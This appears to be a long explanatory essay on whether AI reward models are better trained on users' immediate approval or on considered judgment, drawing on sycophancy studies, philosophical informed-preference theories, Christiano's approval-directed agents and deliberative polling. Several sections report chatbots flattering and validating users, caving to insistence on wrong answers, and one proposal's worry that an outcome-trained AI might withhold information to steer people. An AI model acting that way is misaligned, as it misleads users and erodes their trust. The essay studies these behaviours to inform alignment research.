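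The data is thin. The 29 changed ratings for clarity, for example, may come from as few as four participants. All 29 fell, which would be overwhelming evidence if they came from 29 people, but the p-value is 0.068. The usual approximation for the researchers' test gives that value when only four people change their ratings and all move in the same direction.

The ratings could also drop for other reasons. If people start near the top of a five-point scale, random variation will lower more ratings than it raises. Being asked repeatedly may make people more critical, and one participant said the surveys had drawn their attention to how affirming the chatbot was. The researchers also mention hindsight bias, people's tendency to think, once they know how something turned out, that they should have seen it coming.

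Some later ratings are also hard to interpret. One participant used a suggested travel itinerary to choose sights and hotels, but rearranged the schedule and checked the prices elsewhere. If such a person lowers their rating, the new rating doesn't show a reward model which part of the answer disappointed them. Another participant read several papers after discussing a school project with a chatbot, and then raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy.

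Eight people are enough to show that such revisions happen and that an extension can collect them. Researchers would need far more people and a comparison group to find out how large the revisions usually are, or whether they would change a trained model.

### When approval and results come apart

Researchers can also compare people's immediate ratings of an answer with how the answer affects them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

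Participants who received the affirming replies felt more in the right, by roughly 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10%. In two of the experiments, they still rated the quality of the replies about 9% higher, according to the preprint.

We don't know whether these people would have lowered their ratings later, because the researchers collected all the ratings straight after the exchange. They also measured willingness to apologise but didn't follow up to see who apologised. Time alone may not change people's minds. According to the preprint, the affirming chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, and a user who never hears the other side has little reason to revise a rating later.

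Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both approval and performance. They used different instructions to give one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. The "objective" persona was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Two sycophantic personas were told to agree and validate, one mildly and one strongly, and a baseline persona received no such instructions. All four did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions, but their results differed when a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers (first column of figures).

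| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions that changed an opinion | Discussions that lowered confidence | Gain in writing score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

The other columns come from two studies with real users. In one, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In the other, 198 people each wrote two emails and revised them using the AI's feedback.

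In the policy discussions, people rated the objective persona lowest. On five-point scales, they gave it 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic persona. They gave it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. Yet people changed their opinions at about the same rate with all four personas, and in the writing study, the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between personas. Writers who judged the AI only by their final emails would have had little reason to prefer any persona.

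That doesn't show that people would come to prefer the objective persona. The emails were short complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, and honest criticism might help more on a harder task. But in this study, the objective persona probably improved the final emails by no more than 0.18 points out of five compared with the baseline.

Compared with the baseline, the objective persona did shift people's answers towards disagreement with the policy statements, though not necessarily away from their own starting view or towards a correct one. It also lowered their confidence more often, but the overall difference between the four personas in these drops narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Whether losing confidence about a four-day week is good depends on how well founded the confidence was.

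Neither sycophantic persona earned significantly better ratings than the baseline, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time on standard tests. Based on this study, training on immediate approval would make a blunt model about as agreeable as the baseline, but not much more. It's unclear what people disliked about the objective persona, because its instructions changed its tone as well as how often it agreed. A warmer version might have disagreed just as often without being rated poorly. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately and found that it made no significant difference to how affirming replies influenced people's judgments, but that finding doesn't show whether tone affected how people rated the replies in Naveed and Fain's study.

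An experiment with real money found a similar split. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. ChatGPT affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and people found it more trustworthy and convincing. But there were no statistically significant differences in the average donation, which was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

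Maier and colleagues also criticise the finding by Cheng and colleagues that AI affirms people 49% more often than humans do. Most of the human replies in that comparison came from Reddit, where people expect an argument. This casts doubt on the size of the gap, but the 87% and 47% figures come from a fairer comparison and show a gap in the same direction.

### Telling a revision from noise

People also change their ratings when nothing has happened in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, ten participants compared pairs of answers to their own past questions. Three days later they judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They kept their preference 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% of the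 time when they had called it "slightly better".

So a developer who sees a third of preferences change after three days shouldn't conclude that reflection changed them. Still, noise of this kind does less damage than it might seem. Suppose that everyone has a settled preference and that each rating matches it with probability q. Two ratings agree if both match it or both miss it:

> q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68

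This gives q = 0.8, so four ratings in five reflect what the person really prefers. If 60% of people would call the nurse's plan irresponsible, 56% of the noisy ratings will do so. Under the tuning formula with β at 0.1, a model trained on those ratings would call it irresponsible 92% of the time instead of 98%, because random noise shrinks the majority without reversing it. A real change of mind can reverse the majority, as it did when the public's view moved from 60% to 45% after a weekend of discussion and the model's share of such answers fell to 12%.

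The calculation is rough, because some of the ten participants may really have changed their minds, and anyone who called the answers "about the same" the second time counted as inconsistent. But it suggests that in a study of later ratings, the number of changes matters less than whether they go mostly in one direction, and whether that tendency is stronger than among people who rated twice without learning anything new.

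Some judgments are also more consistent than others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators score the similarity of two answers, then score them again in reverse order after a long delay. On a five-point scale, they gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning. Repeating an exact score is harder than preferring the same answer twice, so people may be less consistent in their preferences than in their judgments of similarity. With only 24 repeats, though, the evidence for this is weak.

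Some irrelevant influences on ratings are systematic. Users in *Worth the Wait?* (2026) judged answers that appeared all at once more harshly than the same answers shown gradually. If one model's answers always appear all at once, collecting more votes won't remove the penalty, because it affects every vote.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' emotional strain could work in the same way. Paid annotators may spend long shifts reading about abuse, violence or self-harm, often with little support. They hypothesise that sustained strain leads annotators to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If strain affected 20% of ratings and made raters 15 percentage points more likely to pick the validating answer in those cases, an even split would become 53% to 47%, however many raters the developer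 hired. With β at 0.1, the tuned model would give the validating answer 77% of the time.

Those figures are invented, and nobody has tested the hypothesis. The evidence that this sort of work is distressing comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that strain changes preference ratings. The most direct test would check whether individual raters prefer validation more as their exposure to distressing material increases, but only companies that hold the raters' records could run it. If the hypothesis is right, a rater returning from a week off might judge an answer differently without having learned or reconsidered anything.

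## What makes a judgment considered

The nurse could read the café's lease on Monday, see that it runs for five years, and be grateful for the chatbot's warning. By Friday, after an evening choosing tiles with her sister, she might have put the lease out of her mind and resent the warning. Her later rating would take less into account, so a developer who wants considered judgments has to decide which changes in a person improve their judgment. The developer also has to explain why the nurse, who has made up her mind, should care what an improved version of her would think.

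Philosophers have worked on both problems for more than a century, usually to explain what makes something good for a person. Getting what we want can leave us worse off. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Informed-preference theorists still think her good depends on her desires, but on the desires she would have if she knew more.

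### What an informed person would want

In *The Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907), Henry Sidgwick considered the proposal that a person's good is whatever they would desire now if they foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of every course open to them. Imagination matters as much as foresight. The nurse might know that cafés lose money in winter without having pictured herself telling her sister in February that they can't pay the baker. Sidgwick didn't quite accept the proposal, because he found it too elaborate to be what people ordinarily mean by "good" and thought the word also implied something about what it is reasonable to desire.

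John Rawls built on Sidgwick in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). For Rawls, a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose with *deliberative rationality*, meaning with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. Since nobody has full awareness, he advises people to find out what they reasonably can and to stop when more reflection is no longer worth the time. By that standard, the nurse's choice can be rational even if it leads to bankruptcy.

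Rawls uses the phrase *considered judgments* differently, for moral judgments that people make in conditions favourable to judging well. He sets aside those made with hesitation, in fear or anger, or by someone who stands to gain from the answer. People then look for principles that fit the remaining judgments. Where the two conflict, they revise one or the other until everything fits. Rawls calls this state *reflective equilibrium*. The nurse might start from the principle that parents must never gamble with their children's security. But her own parents spent everything they had to emigrate, and she thinks they were right. She has to qualify the principle or change her mind about her parents. Rawls doesn't promise that two people who do this will agree.

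If the chatbot's developers are asking whether the café would be good for the nurse, her own tastes are part of the evidence. But if they are asking whether any parent may take such a risk, her longing for the café is a reason to discount her answer. The doubt Lambert reports about letting people rate answers to their own requests is therefore stronger for moral questions than for personal ones.

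Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), describes something closer to a procedure, which he calls *cognitive psychotherapy*. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they bear on a desire. Brandt calls the desire rational if it would survive this process. Nobody may praise, scold, reward or use loaded words during it, because he wants only the facts to affect the desire. He limits those facts to what the science and public evidence of the person's time can support. If the nurse's dream goes back to one blissful afternoon in a Lisbon café, repeatedly picturing ordinary afternoons might weaken it.

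The economist John Harsanyi needed a similar idea because, as a utilitarian, he wanted policy to satisfy people's preferences but knew that many preferences rest on mistakes. His essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), separates the preferences people show in their behaviour from their *true preferences*. True preferences are the ones people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi also excludes preferences that spring from sadism, envy or malice, even if they would survive reflection. In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he used the term *informed preferences* instead.

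But an improved person may need different things from the actual one. The nurse, for example, could use a lot of information that someone who knows everything would already have. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, deals with this by turning the improved person into an adviser. He imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their surroundings, along with flawless reasoning about means and ends. This improved person, A+, then considers what to want if placed in A's actual position.

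Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise he is dehydrated and milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how little Lonnie likes clear fluids and how fast they would help, so he would want Lonnie to want those instead. The nurse's adviser would likewise know how the café would do, how she sleeps when she owes money and how much strain her marriage can take. The adviser might tell her to work weekends in somebody else's café before deciding whether to sign.

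The table gives what each theorist leaves unchanged about the person, and what weight the result has for the person as they actually are.

| Theorist | What stays fixed | Authority over the actual person |
|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | The person's present character and inclinations, except where knowledge alters them | It describes their good, but Sidgwick thinks reason has to add something |
| Rawls | Their own aims and situation | It settles their good, and people who choose this way need not blame themselves if things go badly |
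| Brandt | The psychological laws by which desires grow and fade | It appeals to anyone who would rather not have desires that the facts would dissolve |
| Harsanyi | Their own tastes, unless hostile to others | It replaces their observed preferences when a policymaker weighs people's welfare |
| Railton | Their constitution and circumstances | It shows what is good for them, and learning it tends to weaken a contrary desire, though logic may not require them to give it up |

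None of these accounts implies that an informed person is virtuous. Railton accepts that some people may have a real interest in things others find repulsive, and he would rather call those things cruel or philistine than deny that they could be good for anyone.

### Objections to the informed adviser

In a 1988 article on Brandt, David Velleman objected that the same fact can be presented in different ways. To use invented figures, the nurse could read that 30% of new cafés close within two years, or that 70% stay open, or she could watch a film of one couple selling their espresso machine. All three could be accurate, and each might leave her wanting something different. Asking for the most vivid version doesn't solve the problem, because a sentence and a film can each be as vivid as its medium allows.

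Sobel's reason for informing people suggests a partial reply. He thinks informing people should give them an accurate understanding of what an option would be like, so the better presentation is the one that conveys this. This standard may be enough to choose between reading a sentence about fourteen-hour days and working them for a week. It helps less with risk, because a film about one failed café looks the same whether 5% of cafés fail or 50% do.

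In a 1994 paper, Sobel himself raised a harder problem. To compare a life in the hospital with a life in the café, the adviser needs to know what each is like from the inside. Gwern sets out the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. If the adviser doesn't live the lives, the adviser lacks some knowledge of them. If the adviser lives them one after another and remembers them all, the later ones won't feel as they would to someone who had known nothing else. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, the verdicts reached at different stages may conflict, and Sobel sees no way to decide which counts.

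Connie Rosati made two related objections in 1995. The first, according to the review by Norlin (1995), is that only a certain kind of person can appreciate some lives. One person might attend closely to others' feelings while another is resolutely obtuse. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that they would have no character of their own from which to prefer one. The second objection concerns the adviser's authority. A woman who freely points out her friends' faults may not understand the discomfort she causes. To understand it, her adviser would have to feel for the friends, and would then care about things she doesn't. She might reasonably ask why that person's wishes should guide her.

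Several writers have replied. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise, much as people rank flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa doubts that the adviser needs to live a life in order to assess it. On authority, Beaulieu argues in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals about who to become are already part of what motivates them. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, the advice connects with something she cares about. Gwern rejects the assumption that the adviser must never err, since hardly any way of making moral decisions could meet that standard.

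Norlin points out that Rosati's objections apply to advisers who know everything there is to know, but not to an account on which the person knows only what they are capable of knowing. This more modest account is less neat philosophically, and somebody has to set the limit on what the person knows. But it suits a developer, because a briefing can give ordinary people only a limited amount of information.

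David Enoch asked in 2005 why a person's desires need improving at all. We replace a watch's flat battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch made it three o'clock by pointing to three, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Enoch argues that correcting people's desires likewise makes sense only if those desires are meant to detect a good that exists independently of them, which these theorists deny. Sobel replies that careful testers have people cleanse their palates between ice creams so that each reaction is to the flavour itself, not to the previous one or to toothpaste. This makes sense even if people's reactions alone determine which flavour they like best.

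The answer affects what a considered judgment can be used for. If Enoch is right, the nurse's informed opinion is one source of evidence among several, and a study of what happened to people like her might be a better one. If Sobel is right, such a study matters because of how she would respond to it, and nothing overrides her own properly informed response. Enoch's view seems more natural for the length of a lease, and Sobel's for whether she would enjoy the work.

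Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asks how anybody could work out what the adviser would want. David is miserable in a foreign city and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. If we can predict his adviser's wish only by already knowing that music is good for David, the theory is circular. If we predict it from his present love of music, his good depends on his current state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. And if David would love music only once informed, it is unclear what reason the actual David has to go, since he feels nothing for music. Railton can partly answer this last objection, because the adviser chooses for David as he is, indifference included. But we would still have to guess how the adviser would weigh a love of music David could acquire against his present indifference.

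Jon Elster's objection concerns desires that circumstances have already shaped. In *Sour Grapes* (1983) he calls these *adaptive preferences*, like that of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. People often stop wanting something because they can't have it, without noticing that this is the reason. If every bank refuses to lend a nurse the money to open a shop, she might come to believe that running one was never for her. Elster contrasts this with learning. If she has tried both kinds of work and prefers nursing, she will probably still prefer it when a bank offers her a loan, whereas an adapted preference may disappear.

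Facts alone may not undo the adaptation, because she could learn everything about cafés and still not want one. An informed-preference theorist can reply that the relevant facts include how she came to feel this way and how she would feel if she were offered a loan. That helps in some cases, but people can learn where a preference came from and still keep it. It is then hard to tell whether they have made peace with their lives or just given up. The risk for training is that a panel of people with few options could think carefully and still favour answers that encourage others like them to aim low.

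### Whether there is a settled preference to find

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) make a related criticism of behavioural economists who try to correct for errors in people's choices. They argue that these economists picture a rational agent with consistent preferences trapped inside a fallible human being, whose preferences should appear once lapses of attention and self-control are removed. Infante and colleagues know of no psychological evidence that such an agent exists. They imagine a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. Even with perfect attention, information and reasoning, he might feel like cake in one case and fruit in the other, and it is hard to say what mistake he would be making.

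Railton allows for this in part by saying that A+ may find several sets of wants equally good, which makes a person's good plural without making it mysterious. The criticism does not apply to a case like Lonnie's, where there is plainly a mistake. It is strongest where the facts don't settle the choice, which may be true when the nurse weighs work she would love against money her children might need.

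Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced some of the best-known evidence that people construct preferences when asked for them. In a 1971 study they offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet when asked to pick one, but named a higher price for the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people did this in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but reproduced it with real money. The usual explanation is that people start from the amount they could win when they name a price, but give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose.

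Taking longer doesn't obviously remove this kind of conflict, because a person could take time over both the choice and the price and still be inconsistent. A nurse who compares the congratulations with the warnings might likewise favour one, but score the other higher when she sees each alone. Lambert raises a broader problem in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. Developers often justify giving an answer a single numerical reward by citing a 1947 theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that preferences obeying certain axioms can be represented by one number. Lambert thinks that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF, since preferences depend on framing and combine many qualities.

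The evidence on constructed preferences also weakens the earlier estimate that four ratings in five match what a person really prefers. When people form a preference on the spot, a second rating that differs from the first isn't necessarily an error.

Some constructed preferences are better than others. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, hold that people compute preferences from reasons and values. Those reasons can be false. If a nurse prefers the café because a misreading led her to believe she can leave after a year, correcting that belief improves her preference, whether or not she had one before anyone asked.

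### From informed preferences to approval-directed AI

AI researchers took up the idea because they also needed a better target than what people happen to want. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Gwern noted that this closely resembles the informed-preference theories, and that objections to one may count against the other.

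Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed *approval-directed* agents in 2014. In his example, an AI called Arthur works for a man called Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. In Christiano's later post *Abstract approval-direction*, V(*a*) is how good the operator would consider action *a* "upon reflection", and the agent chooses the action that maximises V.

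Despite its name, Christiano's proposal targets considered judgment rather than the first reactions that most reward models learn to predict. Its built-in limit is that Arthur takes an action only if it would look good to Hugh. If Hugh is a mediocre chess player who can't see why a brilliant move works, Arthur won't play it.

More reflection would make Hugh a better judge, but Christiano worried that after thinking for a very long time, Hugh might care less about the real world or become convinced that he lives in a simulation. Christiano preferred something like what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk in normal conditions. The nurse would still be recognisably herself after a few hours, which is enough time to read a lease but not to learn accountancy.

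Christiano later described a way to get more thought out of an ordinary day, called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine. He can ask it smaller questions, and it answers each one as he would if he had the same machine to consult. The nurse's question about the café might break into questions about the lease, winter takings and unpaid leave, and each of those into smaller ones. No copy of Hugh thinks for longer than usual, but together the copies could do years of work. Christiano offered this as a precise version of a person's enlightened judgment. It assumes that hard questions can be divided into pieces that somebody can answer without seeing the whole. That seems easier to do for the lease than for whether the nurse would be happy.

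Later proposals for finding people's "actual preferences" through deliberation differ mainly in who or what does the thinking. Real people might deliberate together, software might simulate them, or a trained model might predict a conclusion without anyone working through the steps. A method that more closely resembles real people thinking isn't necessarily better, because people make predictable mistakes, and one person alone with a problem for a year may get stuck or talk himself into something strange. There is also no agreed test of whether the result is a person's actual preference, because philosophers disagree about what an actual preference is.

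### Training on standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to drop preferences as the target altogether. They call a preference a "thin" notion because it ranks two options without including the reasons. Concepts such as helpfulness and honesty are thicker because they combine description with evaluation. Two raters may both prefer the warnings, one because they are accurate and the other because she disapproves of working mothers. A reward model trained only on their choices has no basis for applying one reason rather than the other to the next case.

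They also argue that some values can't be put on one scale. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Even after full reflection, the person may prefer neither option and yet not consider them equally good. The nurse could feel the same way about the café. If an interface makes her pick one of two answers, it records a preference she doesn't have, and a longer briefing wouldn't change that.

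Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake would negotiate. A good assistant would mention the length of the lease whichever answer the nurse prefers. Considered judgment still matters under this approach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour giving more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation when an AI might infer what they value. People can also negotiate the standards hastily or carefully, so the choice between immediate approval and considered judgment arises there too.

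Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also reject preferences, but they don't trust negotiation to replace them because, they argue, it may endorse destructive values if the parties hold them. They propose a fixed floor, on which an AI pursues competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and leave room for pluralism above it. On this view, advice on a business plan should be judged by whether the business survives, not by whether its owner liked the advice. They add that an AI trained only on outcomes might learn to withhold information to get people to abandon doomed plans, so they make honesty a limit that no good outcome can override.

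Kazeev and Phan defend the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to meet. So they too rely on considered judgment, but about the rules for an AI rather than its individual answers. The nurse might sincerely agree, on a calm day, that a chatbot should correct her when she misreads a contract, and still mark it down when it does. A developer who trusts her judgment about the rule has a reason to discount her rating of the answer. But the floor wouldn't settle whether a parent may risk the family's savings, which Kazeev and Phan would presumably count among the legitimate trade-offs they leave open.

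### The judgment a procedure can record

All the informed-preference theories depend on claims about what a person would want. Brandt tried to ground his theory in fact by counting a desire as irrational only so far as repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that the "actually" adds nothing, because the claim still concerns something that hasn't happened. A developer can record only what a person said after receiving particular facts, in a particular order, from someone who chose them.

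Such a record can still be evidence of the hypothetical judgment. Railton reasons that we are fairly confident about the effects of small changes in belief. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would stop wanting to act on his craving. A large change in belief is a series of small ones, so we might work out step by step what he would want if he were fully informed. Railton admits that this holds only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result.

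A developer could test that condition. Five facts about the café can be presented in 120 different orders. If raters who receive them in different orders reach similar verdicts, there is some reason to think the verdicts reflect the facts. If raters who hear about the lease last are much more cautious than those who hear about it first, the ratings partly reflect the order of presentation. A developer could test for Velleman's problem in the same way, by telling some raters what share of cafés close and others what share survive.

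Railton warns that informing a person can disturb the interests in question, and that merely reflecting on a preference can alter it, so even a perfect briefing might change what it is supposed to measure. A nurse who has spent a weekend studying café bankruptcies may be both better informed and more anxious, and either change could explain her new caution.

Training usually adds another step, because the people who deliberate are not the people who later ask for advice. A panel might conclude that most parents should keep a year's income in reserve. The reward model then has to predict from this how the panel would judge an answer to the nurse, and the developer has to hope that she would judge it similarly if she knew what the panel knew. She may not if her husband earns enough to cover the mortgage. "You would agree if you thought about it" is then a guess about her, and whether anyone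 may act on it against her wishes is a separate question. The chatbot can at least show her the clause about the five-year term so that she can check part of the guess.

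## What deliberative polls and citizens' panels do to opinions

It is hard to check whether one nurse would change her mind if she knew more, but researchers have run roughly that test on samples of the public. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to estimate what people would think about an issue if they had good information and time to argue. He has trademarked the name and co-written much of the research evaluating the method, which is a reason for some caution about favorable results.

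### How a deliberative poll works

A good example is America in One Room, which took place over a long weekend in September 2019 at a hotel in Dallas. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure, in which each step guards against a particular problem:

1. Organisers draw a random sample of the population. An open meeting would mostly attract people who already feel strongly.
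2. Everyone in the sample answers a questionnaire before seeing any material, so that nobody has to rely on participants' memories of what they used to think.
3. Participants receive a briefing with the best evidence for and against each proposal. Experts and advisers who disagree with one another check it first, because a slanted briefing could produce whatever result the organisers wanted.
4. Organisers assign people at random to small groups. This stops them from talking only to people they agree with. A trained moderator, who gives no hint of their own opinion, makes sure that arguments on both sides come up.
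5. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts with opposing views, so that no single authority settles the matter.
6. Participants answer the original questions again in private. The groups never vote or try to agree, which reduces the pressure to go along with the majority.
7. A control group answers both questionnaires but doesn't attend. If the news changes everybody's mind that month, the control group's answers should show it.

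Other mini-publics omit some of the steps in a deliberative poll. A citizens' jury has up to about two dozen members, who try to agree on recommendations. Citizens' assemblies are larger and last longer. British Columbia's had about 160 members, who met over successive weekends before making a recommendation. A government may prefer a jury or an assembly because it gives reasons for its advice. But two dozen people are too few to estimate what a whole public would think, and members who have to agree on a text may give way to each other. A deliberative poll produces several hundred separate opinions, which is closer to the data a reward model learns from.

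### America in One Room

NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters for the weekend and a control group of 844. All but three of the 526 stayed to the end. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals before and after, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

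Fishkin and colleagues focus on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On each one, at least 15% of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as those at their party's end. The table gives average ratings for six of the 26.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
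|---|---|---|---|
| Resettle fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
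| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Some of these changes are very large for a single weekend, and the control group's opinions barely changed. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to return legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for the newborn bonds, which a Democratic presidential candidate had made central to his campaign, fell from 62% to 21%.

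The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Compared with the control group, the change was statistically significant on 20. That count includes the trade agreement, which both parties ended up favouring although the gap between them did not shrink significantly.

When Democrats and Republicans moved closer together, they usually did not meet in the middle. On refugees, Democrats became more firmly opposed to the cut, while Republicans went from supporting it to slightly opposing it on average. On the minimum wage, support fell in both parties, and it fell more among Democrats. Overall, participants moved to the left in four of the five areas and to the right on the economy.

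They also came to dislike each other less. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Neither rating changed by more than a point in the control group.

People who had started at 0 or 10 moved toward the middle on all 26 proposals. We should expect some of this anyway, because someone at the end of a scale can't move further out, but the changes remained significant compared with the control group. The people with the most extreme opinions also warmed most to the other party, though they had started out the coldest and so had the most room to warm.

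### What lasted

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the participants and the control group again. By July 2020, ten months after the deliberation in Dallas, participants had moved much of the way back towards their original policy views. Their remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's.

Fishkin and colleagues don't think this undermines the method for consultation, since a government needs the public's opinion while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable if the government is asking once. But if a chatbot were trained on the participants' opinions at the end of the weekend, its answers would continue to reflect those opinions for months after many participants had stopped holding them.

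Whether that would be a mistake depends on why they returned to their earlier opinions. If they forgot the arguments, the opinions they held in September 2019 were better informed, just as the nurse's view of the chatbot's warning is better informed on the day she reads the lease than after she has stopped thinking about it. But if they heard good replies that nobody had made in Dallas, their later opinions may be better. We can't tell from the surveys whether they forgot the arguments, heard new replies, or were swayed by a bitter election campaign.

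Other effects lasted longer. In 2020, participants were following the election campaign more closely than the control group and were more inclined to think their political opinions were worth hearing. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. This difference in knowledge was absent at the end of the weekend and appeared over the following months, so participants had presumably learned this on their own.

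In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump for president by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Some of this gap may have existed before they deliberated in Dallas, because participants included about three Democrats for every two Republicans.

Fishkin and colleagues also built a statistical model of how people in the control group intended to vote, then used it to predict participants' votes from their answers before the event. The predictions were about right for most participants and underestimated support for Biden mainly among people whose policy views were slightly left of centre. They estimate that changes in policy views over the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by about two percentage points overall and six in that group. If their assumptions hold, the effect is real, but it is much smaller than the raw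 comparison suggests.

### Which ingredient does the work

Bringing people to a hotel for a weekend is an expensive way to collect opinions. If the briefing causes most of the change in their opinions, a developer could send it to raters and skip the rest. Two experiments bear on whether it does.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports on a 2002 deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Its 133 participants considered how much service the local airport should offer and whether towns should share the property taxes they collect from new businesses. Everyone received the same booklet in advance. Half of the small groups, chosen at random, spent Saturday morning discussing the airport, and the other half discussed taxes. All participants then filled in the questionnaire before swapping topics. By then, everyone could have read and talked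 informally about both issues, but each person had formally discussed only one.

*Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by the randomised-trials research centre J-PAL, reports that people who discussed tax sharing changed their opinions dramatically, while people who received only the booklet did not change theirs at all. The sessions had less effect on opinions about the airport. The researchers think this is because people already knew the arguments. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles about the airport in the previous year but had mentioned tax sharing only seven times.

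If that explanation is right, immediate approval might be a fair stand-in for considered judgment on much-discussed questions but a poor one on questions people have hardly thought about. But two issues can differ in many ways besides press coverage. Immigration and Obamacare were also well known in 2019, yet Republicans' opinions on both moved a long way in Dallas. Perhaps people can hear a lot about an issue without hearing the other side's best arguments.

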